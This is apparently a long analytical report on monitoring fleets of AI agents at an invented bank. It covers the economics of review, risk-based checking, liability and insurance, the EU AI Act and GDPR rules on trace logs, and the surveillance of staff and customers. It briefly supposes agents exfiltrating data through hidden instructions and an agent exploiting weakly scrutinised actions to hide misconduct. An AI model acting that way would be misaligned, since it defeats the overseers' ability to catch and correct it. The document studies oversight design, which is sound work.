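Suppose an agent would save the bank 60 cents per action on a task that clerks now do. When a review costs $1, the agent's reviews and mistakes together cost 73 cents per action, so the bank keeps the clerks. When a review costs 50 cents, that total falls to 48 cents, and the bank switches to the agent. The agent then causes about 9 cents of harm per action on a task where it previously caused none, although the clerks presumably made mistakes too.

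For tasks that agents already do, the same fall in price reduces harm per action from about 51 cents to 9 cents. If review works as well as the model assumes, the fleet could grow to nearly six times its size before total harm returned to its old level.

Wider permissions are a more serious concern because they raise the damage from each miss. About one harmful action a day gets past the bank's checks. If the bank responds to good monitoring by letting agents approve payments of $100,000 instead of $10,000, a missed fraud could cost ten times as much, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

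Authority can also spread through sub-agents. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3 percent of the principal's intent, a chain of five agents loses 14 percent and a chain of ten loses 26 percent. They recommend that no agent receive more authority than the agent that delegated to it. This rule limits the damage even when monitoring fails, so the bank has reason to keep it when monitoring gets cheaper.

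### Watching everything equally, or watching by risk

So far the bank has applied one review rate to every action. It could instead set a separate rate for each type of action, based on its expected harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 actions, 800 are routine, with an expected harm of 5 cents each; 150 are messages to clients, at 20 cents each; and 50 send data out or approve a client, at $1 each. Errors spread only within each type, again with β = 1.5.

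| Cost of one review | One rate for all: share reviewed | One rate for all: total cost | Rate set by risk: share reviewed | Rate set by risk: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0% | $300 | 12.5% | $189 |
| $0.25 | 64% | $227 | 19% | $150 |
| $0.05 | 100% | $50 | 100% | $50 |

When a review costs 50 cents, the average action isn't dangerous enough to justify one, so a bank that looked only at the average would leave its 50 most dangerous actions unchecked. Sorting actions by risk lets the bank check those 50. This advantage shrinks as reviews get cheaper, and it disappears at 5 cents because the bank checks everything either way. The bank should therefore run its cheap machine checks on every action and use risk to decide which actions get the expensive ones.

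Someone still has to decide what counts as risky. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes sending a step to a person if the company's records contain few similar cases, past cases diverged widely at that step, or a lot of money is involved. The paper applies this to a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. With each situation described in detail, 1.65 percent of decisions had fewer than 50 precedents and 12.5 percent had fewer than 1,000. The bank will therefore send more decisions to people if it requires more precedents before treating a case as familiar.

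The chance that a case will need escalation also grows with each step. If one step in ten needs a person and the steps are independent, an application with six steps has a 53 percent chance of finishing without escalation. Pal and Bhattacharya tested their method by counting a simulated agent's step as correct if it matched what happened next in the records, so an agent that copied the staff's old mistakes would score well. An attacker could also make a harmful action look familiar.

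*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes giving most supervision to tasks where the agent succeeds about 75 percent of the time. Reviewers rarely find errors where an agent is nearly always right, and where it is usually wrong, they end up redoing the work. The rule makes sense when all errors are about equally bad. It could be dangerous for the bank, whose agents are right 99,999 times in 100,000 but could do serious damage the other time.

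Azevedo also calculates how much review a company needs to reach a quality target. If an agent is right 55 percent of the time, reviewers catch 65 percent of the errors in the work they review, and the target is 80 percent accuracy, they must review at least 85 percent of its output. That assumes they choose cases at random. If 90 percent of the errors were in an identifiable half of the work, reviewing that half would be enough.

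Reviewers can also hide an agent's decline, which Azevedo calls masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70 percent of its errors, 90 percent of the final output is correct. If the agent's own accuracy then falls to 50 percent, the final figure falls only to 85 percent. A manager who sees only the final figure may conclude that the agent needs less review. The bank should therefore record how often agents are right before anyone corrects them, and use that number to decide how closely to supervise them. This point follows from arithmetic, although Azevedo's results come mostly from simulations.

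The argument for monitoring all actions equally closely is that nobody knows all the risks in advance, and an agent that could tell which actions get little scrutiny might use them to hide misconduct. Randomly checking some low-risk actions makes this harder.

### How many companies monitor their agents

Many companies still monitor their agents very little. According to the business site Under30CEO, a 2026 New Relic survey found that 22 percent of financial firms run agents with no monitoring. The survey covered 2,575 IT and engineering staff worldwide, including 278 in finance. Thirty-eight percent of the financial group said they monitor agentic systems, compared with 44 percent of the wider group. They expect these shares to reach 75 and 77 percent.

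New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies believe they are behind. Under30CEO also uses the survey to argue that monitoring reduces outages, but the figures don't support this very well. Financial firms monitored their AI less than the wider group did and still had fewer weekly outages (30 percent compared with 36 percent). They may run more reliable systems.

In *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026), Dynatrace, which also sells monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders responsible for agents and found that about half of projects were still trials or pilots. APMdigest's *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point* reports that 47 percent have people review agents' outputs and 41 percent monitor for drift or unusual behaviour. Forty-four percent still use manual methods to review what agents send each other, which would be impractical for a fleet like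 the bank's.

These surveys count companies that do some monitoring, which could mean anything from a dashboard of error rates to a model that reads every trace. They don't measure coverage, the share of a fleet's activity that a monitor examines, and they can't show whether falling prices have led companies to monitor more. New Relic's respondents ranked security, governance, risk and compliance as their main reason for buying monitoring tools, so pressure from regulators and auditors may matter at least as much as price.

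### Liability and insurance

Liability makes the deployer pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. Pal and Bhattacharya mention Air Canada, which was held liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. In the review model, a bank that goes from bearing half the harm to bearing all of it raises its review rate from 22 to 78 percent, even though the price of a review stays the same.

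This works only if the victim can show what happened and the company can pay. A small firm that owns only $1 million, but whose agents could cause $100 million of damage, has little reason to care about the other $99 million. Becker's heavy fines have the same limit. Catalini and colleagues suggest strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, and mandatory insurance, so that an insurer can pay when the company cannot.

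But insurance can weaken the incentive to monitor. If an insurer covers half of each loss and charges the same premium whatever the bank does, the bank again bears half the harm and reviews 22 percent of actions. With full cover, it has no financial reason to review anything. The insurer can restore the incentive by leaving the bank a share of each loss, or by charging less for fleets with good monitoring. To offer that discount, the insurer would need evidence such as the results of planted attacks, because a bank could buy a monitor and ignore its alerts.

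Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start selling guaranteed results and paying if an agent fails. This would favour large firms that can afford big losses, and the researchers think a few such firms might come to dominate careful verification. Agents that share a model are difficult to insure because one flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from hundreds of customers in the same week, whereas house fires seldom happen together. An insurer would therefore want to know which model each fleet uses, and might have to limit how many fleets on the same model it covers.

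## What does the law require monitors to record, and what does it limit?

Liability and insurance give companies financial reasons to monitor their agents. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will also make some monitoring compulsory by requiring companies to keep logs of certain AI systems and watch how they perform. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data, and most agents' traces contain a lot of it.

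Both laws apply to the invented bank. Suppose a woman in Germany applies for an account with an overdraft. She uploads her passport and, to explain three missed loan payments, a hospital letter saying she was seriously ill at the time. An agent reads both documents, requests her credit history and recommends refusing the overdraft. The trace records all of this. The American company that hosts the model receives the text of every call, and an outside vendor that runs the bank's monitor receives a copy of the trace.

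### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Union amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, which mentions "Agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. A company's duties depend mainly on what it uses a system for, and the logging and monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems.

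Some high-risk systems are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act). Others are high-risk because of their use (Annex III). The National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. The agent that handles the woman's overdraft assesses her credit, so it is probably high-risk. An agent that only checked whether passports had expired probably would not be. The full set of duties can therefore apply to some agents in a fleet while very few apply to others.

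The Act divides these duties between the provider, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The bank is probably both, because it built its own agents around the American model. It must also agree in writing with the American company on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.

### What the AI Act requires

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
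| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system, watch its outputs and override it |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent human oversight, monitoring of the system in use, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Post-market monitoring, meaning a planned check on how the system performs once customers use it |
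| 73 | Provider | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities |

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires logs that help identify risks, carry out post-market monitoring and monitor the system in use. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Companies with other systems have to work out which events to log. The article does not mention an agent's reasoning or the documents it reads.

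The rules on human oversight are more demanding. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a legal guide, people must be able to understand what a high-risk system can and cannot do, and to intervene when necessary. *Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to give this work to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A reviewer who could see that an agent was misbehaving but had no power to stop it would not meet this standard. The Act also requires the bank to tell the woman that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about her.

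The deployer must monitor a system according to the system's instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum coverage and no maximum miss rate for a monitor, so a bank that writes the instructions for its own agents has considerable influence over the standard it must meet. A bank fulfils this duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, and it keeps the logs with its other financial records. The Act may therefore change less for a bank than for an employer that uses agents to screen job applicants.

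A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, explains that the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider. The bank is its own provider, so it would report directly, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident.

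The GDPR has a shorter deadline for breaches of personal data. If an agent sent customers' passports to an attacker, the bank would have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice must describe the kinds of people and records affected and give approximate numbers. The bank would struggle to work these out in three days without traces, so the GDPR gives it a reason to keep some records even though it also restricts them.

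#### When the duties begin

The Omnibus moved the starting date for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, but these articles have little effect before those dates because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission must publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves companies like the bank three months to use it before the December date.

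Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The bank might avoid the duties for a while by launching its fleet before the starting date. But it would probably want to replace the model within a year or two, and that could count as a significant change.

### What the GDPR allows in a trace

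The GDPR already applies in full, so the bank has to respect its limits on records. Until December 2027, however, the bank cannot cite the AI Act's duty to keep those records.

The most detailed regulatory guidance on agents so far is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data-protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD). Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes it as the first guidance this detailed from a European authority, and says it followed a shorter commentary by the British regulator in January 2026. The guide treats an agent as a means of using personal data rather than a purpose in itself. An agent therefore raises much the same questions as a human clerk, plus questions about any additional data that the agent and its software collect.

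#### Lawful basis

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a person's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. The bank's legal obligation to identify its customers covers reading the passport. The AEPD says a company needs no new ground if the agent only does what staff did before with the same data. Copying the passport into a trace for a monitor to read goes beyond what staff did, so it needs its own ground.

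The most likely legal ground is legitimate interests. The AEPD accepts this ground for cybersecurity measures that are necessary and proportionate, which would cover a search for hidden instructions in uploaded files. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out the test in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft concerns training data, but the rule it describes is general. The company must have a legitimate interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. From December 2027, the bank can also rely on its legal obligation under the AI Act, but only for the logs that the Act requires.

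#### Purpose limitation

A company must state why it collects personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Checking the woman's trace for errors and attacks is close to the purpose for which she supplied her documents, but using it to decide which loans to advertise to her is not. The AEPD says the bank must tell the people concerned before it uses old data for a new purpose.

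An agent can also change the purpose by itself. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Keivan Navaie describes an agent asked to arrange a doctor's appointment. It finds a hospital note mentioning diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help future sorting. The label is new health information that nobody asked for. The bank's agent would do much the same if it wrote "health risk" in the woman's file.

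#### Minimisation

The bank may use only the data it needs. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on a guest list. The agent could download the whole list, but it could also ask the organiser about that one person. Similarly, the monitor might need the result of the passport check but not the passport number.

Minimisation is harder for a monitor than for an agent, because nobody knows in advance which detail will reveal misconduct. If the bank removes all uploaded text from its traces, the monitor cannot find an instruction hidden in a document. But Anthropic found in its own tests that showing a monitor more doesn't always help. The bank should test what its monitor needs, since it will have to justify sending anything more.

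#### Special categories

The hospital letter is special category data, like information about ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless one of a fixed list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not an exception. The list does include explicit consent, but uploading a letter to explain missed payments is hardly explicit consent for an outside vendor to read it. No other exception clearly covers routine monitoring, so the bank should keep the letter out of the monitor's copy if it can.

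Some regulators' statements are more lenient. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), collecting sensitive data incidentally is not automatically unlawful if the company can demonstrate concrete safeguards before, during and after training. That reasoning applies less easily to the bank. Because it invites customers to explain missed payments, it can expect to receive hospital letters, rather than coming across health data by accident as a company collecting millions of web pages might.

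The Omnibus allows deployers of high-risk systems to use special-category data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The bank might rely on this rule to test whether its agents refuse people who mention an illness more often than others with the same credit history. It could not use the rule to justify keeping every letter in case someone later wants to run a test.

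The slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe a proposed wider exception that would let AI providers process "residual" special-category data when developing and operating AI, under certain conditions. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, which Mondaq reported in January 2026 still had to go through the EU's legislative process. The AI Omnibus, a separate package adopted in July, did not amend the GDPR. The bank should plan for the existing rules, which the proposal might later relax.

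#### Impact assessments and automated decisions

A company must do a data-protection impact assessment before using personal data in ways likely to create a high risk for people, such as large-scale profiling. The bank's assessment should cover both the monitor and the agent, since both read the passports. According to VDE, banks that use high-risk AI to check creditworthiness must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Omnibus lets them reuse relevant parts of the data-protection assessment for this.

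The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing an overdraft could qualify. The bank may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. If the bank uses the contract or consent exception, it must let her put her case to a person and contest the result. The restrictions are tighter if the decision relies on her illness.

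### Access and erasure

The woman can ask the bank for the data it holds about her, and the bank normally has one month to respond. Six months of the fleet's traces contain about 91 million actions, too many for staff to search by hand, so they would need to find her data by a case number. The AEPD warns that logs may contain information about an agent's users as well as its subjects, and even about people whose data should not be there. The hospital letter, for example, probably names a doctor. The bank must be able to give the woman her own data without revealing anyone else's.

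She can also ask the bank to correct or erase data. If the agent misread the expiry date on her passport, the bank should correct her file. But an accurate log has to show that the agent misread the date, so the bank should add the correction to the log as a new event and leave the old one in place.

Erasure is harder. The bank can refuse to erase the passport copy for as long as the law requires it to keep one. It would have much less reason to keep the letter once the time for disputing its decision has passed. Navaie points out in *From Rights to Runtime* that deletion has to reach transcripts, summaries, caches, outside tools and backups, as well as embeddings, the numerical representations a system uses to find similar text. Deletion from backups may have to wait until a later purge.

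An append-only log makes this worse because the bank can't easily remove one letter from it. The simplest solution is to store documents elsewhere and put only a reference in the log. The bank can then delete the letter without changing the record of what the agent did.

### Six months, but no longer than necessary

The AI Act requires the bank to keep logs for at least six months, while the GDPR bars it from keeping data that identify people for longer than its purposes require. If the bank finishes with the woman's application after two weeks, these rules seem to conflict.

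The AI Act's retention rules are mostly compatible with the GDPR. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data-protection law. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) contains the same exception for providers. Complying with a legal duty is also a valid purpose under the GDPR. If the AI Act requires a particular log entry, the bank needs to keep it for six months. But the Act requires only a record of relevant events, not a complete copy of everything the agent read.

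| Part of the woman's trace | Does the log need it? | How the bank could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, tools called, results, model version | Yes | Keep for at least six months under a case number |
| Monitor's verdict and reviewer's decision | Yes | Keep for at least six months, with access limited to those who need it |
| Passport scan and number | It needs only the result of the check | Keep one copy in the customer file and a reference in the log |
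| Hospital letter | It needs only the fact that the agent opened a document | Keep it out of the log and refer to it by a neutral name |
| Agent's reasoning | Unclear | Restrict access, and remove health details where possible |
| Copies of calls at the model's host | Not if the bank has its own log | Agree on early deletion in the contract |

The neutral name matters because an entry such as "read oncology letter" would reveal her illness even if the letter were gone. The entries in the first two rows are still personal data as long as the bank can match the case number to her, so she keeps her rights over them.

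The agent's reasoning is the hardest part because it may include a sentence such as "The missed payments are explained by illness, but the illness could return." Deleting that sentence would protect the woman's health data, but it would also destroy the best evidence that the agent counted her illness against her, which she might need to challenge the refusal. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full reasoning behind refusals under restricted access until the time for a challenge has passed, and to remove health details from the rest much sooner. The bank would still need a legal exception to keep health data. The exception for legal claims might cover an actual dispute, but whether it covers every refusal that could lead to one is less certain.

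The words "unless provided otherwise" also leave room for disagreement about whether the GDPR can shorten the six-month minimum. The GDPR sets no period for logs, only the principle that a company must not keep personal data longer than necessary. If every company could use that principle to choose a shorter period, the minimum would mean very little. But the Act's reference to data-protection law would have little point if only a specific period in another law could shorten the six months. A company can avoid most of the problem by keeping personal details out of the log.

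Official guidance may settle some of this. In its annual report, the EDPB (2026) promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the AI Act and data-protection law interact. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a draft could appear soon and a final version by the end of the year.

#### Keeping traces for longer

Six months is a minimum, and the bank might want to keep records much longer. OpenAI's review of its stored records found incidents that were months old, and unfair treatment of one group of applicants may take just as long to show up. Storage is cheap, so in practice the GDPR limits retention far more than cost does. The AEPD lists excessive retention among the threats from agents, but it also lists traceability, which depends on keeping records, among the safeguards.

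The bank therefore needs a separate reason for each retention period. It could keep flagged cases until it has investigated them and keep the bare event log for longer, but delete most full traces earlier. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep data for longer if an investigation needs it. This power covers agents that the company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for some systems, including certain ones from financial institutions. A company that deletes traces automatically must be able to stop the deletion if it receives an order.

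### Who is responsible for each copy

The bank, the model's host and the monitoring vendor all hold some of the woman's data. Under the GDPR, each company's role depends on what it does with the data, so it can be a processor for one use and a controller for another.

| Holder | Use of the data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Decides to record and monitor the agents | Controller |
| Model host | Runs the model on the bank's instructions | Processor |
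| Model host | Trains its next model on the calls | Controller for that use |
| Monitoring vendor | Flags suspicious actions for the bank | Processor |
| Monitoring vendor | Improves a monitor that it sells to others | Controller for that use |
| Credit bureau | Supplies a credit history from its own records | Controller |

A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. If the vendor wants to use the bank's traces to improve its product, it needs its own lawful basis, and the bank needs one for sharing the data. The same may apply when a host searches its customers' calls for misuse. A host that searches its logs for a canary is helping the victim of an attack rather than its own customer, so it would probably be the controller for that search. The AEPD accepts that such additional uses can be lawful, but it expects the bank to know about them, check the contracts and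 document where the data go, including any transfers to the processors' subcontractors or abroad.

Roles can change while an agent is working. Navaie notes in his IAPP article that an outside tool may be a processor on one call and decide the purpose of the processing on the next. He suggests a register that software consults at each call. This would be more useful than a contract reviewed a year ago, but a lawyer would still have to classify each tool before software could look it up.

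#### Does removing names change the roles?

The bank could pseudonymise a trace before sending it to the vendor by replacing the woman's name and passport number with a code. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data may be personal for the organisation with the key but anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The Board still had to inform the commenters of who would receive their data, because it could identify them when it collected the comments.

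Under the draft guidelines on anonymisation that the EDPB published in July 2026, a monitoring vendor that receives only codes can still hold personal data. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), a processor would have to adopt the controller's point of view. The bank can match the code to the woman, so her trace remains personal data for the vendor too. Many software contracts let a vendor use "anonymised" customer data to improve its products, and the draft would make such clauses much harder to rely on.

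*Privacy Corner* finds the EDPB's reasoning hard to follow, because the same data could be free of restrictions if the bank sent them to an independent company. But the result makes sense for monitoring, because the vendor reports individual cases for the bank to act on, and the bank can only do that if somebody can connect a code to a customer. The consultation on the draft was due to end on 30 October 2026, and the final version could differ.

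Coding is worthwhile even if the GDPR still applies, because it limits the damage if the vendor loses the data and strengthens the bank's claim to a legitimate interest. But it may not completely hide the woman's identity, since a letter that mentions a rare illness and a small town could identify her without her name.

### Do agents fit data-protection law at all?

*When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws*, in the National Law Review (2026), argues that the GDPR assumes a company can say beforehand what data it will use and why, which nobody can know when an agent decides for itself how to do a task. Agents also reuse information, so one that begins by counting someone's steps from a fitness tracker might later infer burnout or a heart condition. According to the article, the agent cannot stop halfway through a task to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The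 article adds that strict data minimisation is no longer feasible if society wants the benefits of these systems, because they depend on having plenty of context.

The article acknowledges that defenders of the current law reply that a company can state a broad purpose at the start. This solves the problem only if the purpose still rules something out. "Assessing applications for accounts and overdrafts" does not allow an agent to study a customer's health for marketing, but "improving our service" allows almost anything.

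In reply, Navaie argues that the principles are sound but that companies have to build them into the software. In *From Rights to Runtime*, he proposes a gate that checks whether each call to an outside tool fits the stated purpose, whether the tool needs each piece of data, and whether the data may go to that destination. The gate blocks any call that no rule covers. In his example, a travel agent's software contacts a hotel with the city, dates and a passport number, and the gate removes the passport number because the hotel doesn't need it. The trace that records these decisions could also serve as evidence under the AI Act.

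The claim that an agent cannot stop halfway is too strong, because Anthropic's coding agent already waits for a check before certain actions. A check on data could work similarly. But Navaie's gate works best for clear questions, such as whether a hotel needs a passport number. It would have more trouble with an inference the agent makes in its own reasoning, because no data leave the system at that point. Navaie also admits that his controls require extra computing and staff, delay the agent, and can block legitimate work or miss violations. He doesn't measure how well his design works, and the critics' article doesn't test its claims either.

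The design reply seems convincing for an agent with a narrow job, like the bank's. The critics have a better case against a general assistant that can read someone's whole mailbox. Monitoring even a narrow agent raises some of the same difficulty, because the monitor's purpose is to find misconduct that nobody has thought of yet. If the bank discovers a new kind of fraud and wants to search last year's traces for it, it must determine whether that search is compatible with what it told customers when they applied, and whether it should still have the traces.

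## When does watching agents become surveillance of people?

A bank that searches last year's agent traces for a new kind of fraud is looking for misbehaving agents, but it also looks through records about everyone those agents dealt with. Watching agents becomes surveillance of people when someone uses the records to follow or judge a person rather than an agent, or could do so at will. Until recently, few organisations could afford to do this to many people at once.

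### When following someone was expensive

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) compares what American federal agents would spend to track a suspect with different methods.

| Method | Staff needed | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit with five cars | Five agents at all times | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | Two agents at all times | $105 | $70,760 |
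| GPS device on the suspect's car | Two agents for two hours | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | None in the field | $0.04 | $30 |

The five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device, mainly because human agents have to stay on duty day and night. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls barriers such as this expense structural privacy rights. No legislature created them, but they protect people as a law would, and lawmakers can replace them with legal limits when technology removes them.

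Bankston and Soltani turn this into a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. The rule fits the US Supreme Court's decisions, which allowed police to use a beeper in 1983 but objected to GPS tracking in 2012. Bankston and Soltani admit the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. They answer the objection that their rule punishes the police for being efficient by saying that efficiency is desirable but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

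In *US v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, to police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The majority objected to the police attaching the device, but five justices, in two separate opinions, objected to the long tracking itself. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so the police would do it only in an unusually important case.

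In 2018 the Court applied this reasoning to phone companies' records. Investigators had used them to plot a robbery suspect's movements over 127 days without showing probable cause, according to Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Such records also cover past movements, so the police don't have to decide in advance whom to follow.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the protection to much shorter periods. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained data from Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data is a search. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why this invades someone's privacy when an officer may follow the same person for two hours. The majority answered that the police could pick any two hours, after the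 event, from a database covering hundreds of millions of people.

### How far the argument applies to agents

A complete record of what someone's agents did for them would reveal more about them than a record of their movements. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. If an agent booked the appointment, its trace would probably show the reason.

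Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of collecting locations but not of reviewing them. The invented bank can store a year of traces for about $15 a month, so the cost of reading the traces is what protected people. At the prices assumed earlier, the first check is 2,500 times cheaper than having a person spend 30 seconds reading an action, and the second is 25 times cheaper, so both are well past the tenfold line.

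The rule works less well when prices fall gradually. If the price of reading halves every year, it never falls tenfold in a single year, but after four years it is one-sixteenth of what it was. Anyone applying the rule to agents would have to choose a fixed starting point, such as the cost of a human reader.

The argument is also weaker where people were already reading the material. Bank clerks have long read customers' passports and credit files, so a monitor that reads them takes away less privacy than one that reads someone's private letters. The US Supreme Court makes a similar distinction. In *Chatrie*, it compares Location History to emails and calendars, which users regard as their own even though Google stores them, but in 1976 it ruled that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's copies of their cheques. A personal assistant's trace resembles a calendar,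 while the bank's onboarding agent's trace is closer to a cheque. *Chatrie* doesn't settle either case, and the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not a private bank.

### Whose lives appear in traces

Users direct an agent for their own purposes. Suppose the woman who applied to the bank for an overdraft used a personal AI assistant to search her mailbox for the hospital letter and compare several lenders. Its trace covers her illness, her debts and the banks that turned her down. She could switch to an assistant that keeps no records, but only if she knows what hers keeps. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn on Location History without saying in the prompt how often it would record their location, and the Court refused to treat this as voluntary sharing.

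Employees direct agents as part of their job, so an officer at the bank can't easily refuse to use one. If the agent takes its 500 daily actions during her eight-hour shift, it leaves an entry about once a minute, twice as often as Location History records a location. The entries show when she gave instructions, how long she took to approve a step and how often she overruled the agent.

Outsiders are people an agent deals with or reads about, such as a bank's applicants, the directors listed in a company register or a doctor named in a hospital letter. They have the least choice, and many don't know an agent is involved.

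### Employees in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights set out the main test for monitoring staff in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had asked a sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions. The company recorded his messages for about a week, including private ones to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. It had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether it warned him beforehand that it might read his messages. The European court found that Romania had failed to protect his private life, and listed the factors national courts should examine in such cases.

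| Question for the court | In the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice in advance? | Officers should know that traces include their own instructions |
| How far does the monitoring go, and how many people see the results? | The times of instructions reveal less than their text |
| Does the employer have legitimate reasons? | Preventing attacks on agents is a good reason, but reading private messages needs a stronger one |
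| Would a less intrusive method work? | The monitor could check an agent's actions without the officer's name |
| What are the consequences for the employee? | Correcting an agent affects her less than a warning or dismissal |
| Does the employee have adequate safeguards? | The bank should not open the content of messages unless it warned her that it might |

The test allows employers to monitor staff covertly in some cases. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket that suspected its staff of serious theft, although the cashiers had not been warned. The cameras ran for ten days in an area open to the public. A monitor that permanently reads every officer's instructions, when no one is under suspicion, would be harder to justify on those grounds.

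German employees also have a collective say in monitoring. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before introducing technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The bank's trace recorder would therefore probably need agreement even if the bank wanted to monitor only its agents. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

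A Hamburg labour court reached a different result in a 2024 case about a company that let its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the works council had no say under this rule because the employer couldn't see what the accounts recorded. It may therefore matter more who can read the trace than whether one exists.

The works council could ask the bank to keep officers' names out of traces and never to use the traces in performance reviews. The AI Act gives the bank another reason to accept this, because it classifies AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Ranking officers by their traces could therefore bring the monitor itself under the rules for high-risk systems.

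### Employees in the United States

American law requires less of private employers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, with exceptions for consent and for companies that run their own message systems. Companies often rely on a policy that tells employees to expect no privacy on company equipment. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring and to have them acknowledge it. The notice law doesn't require employers to show that the monitoring is necessary or that no milder method would work.

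The United States has no equivalent of the works council's right to approve monitoring technology, although an employer with unionized staff may have to bargain over it. If the invented bank opened a New York office, it could probably meet the notice rule with a form, but in Frankfurt it would have to negotiate what the monitor records and who reads the records.

### Monitoring agents while seeing less of people

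Technical measures can limit what a monitor reveals about people, whatever the law requires. They differ in who can still see the data and in which kinds of misconduct they make harder to find.

#### Redaction at capture

The bank's software can remove names, passport numbers and health details before it writes an action to the trace, so the trace contains none of them for anyone to leak, misuse or demand. Navaie recommends removing such details as early as possible so that less data moves through the system.

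If the software removes email addresses to protect customers, it may also remove the address to which an agent sent the passports, which is the best evidence of the attack. A later review can't recover it. One remedy is to keep addresses that aren't in the customer's file, since those are the suspicious ones.

Redaction is also unreliable on ordinary prose. A program can recognise a passport number by its format, but it can't recognise every sentence that identifies someone. If the fleet recorded 100,000 names a day and the software removed 99 percent of them, six months of traces would still contain about 180,000 names.

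#### Pseudonyms with separately held keys

The bank can replace each name with a code and give the key to a separate department, which reveals a name only for a good reason. The monitor can still connect actions that concern the same customer, so it detects almost as much as before. It mainly loses the information in the names themselves. For example, it can't check whether the name on a passport matches the application, so other software has to compare them before the bank replaces the names.

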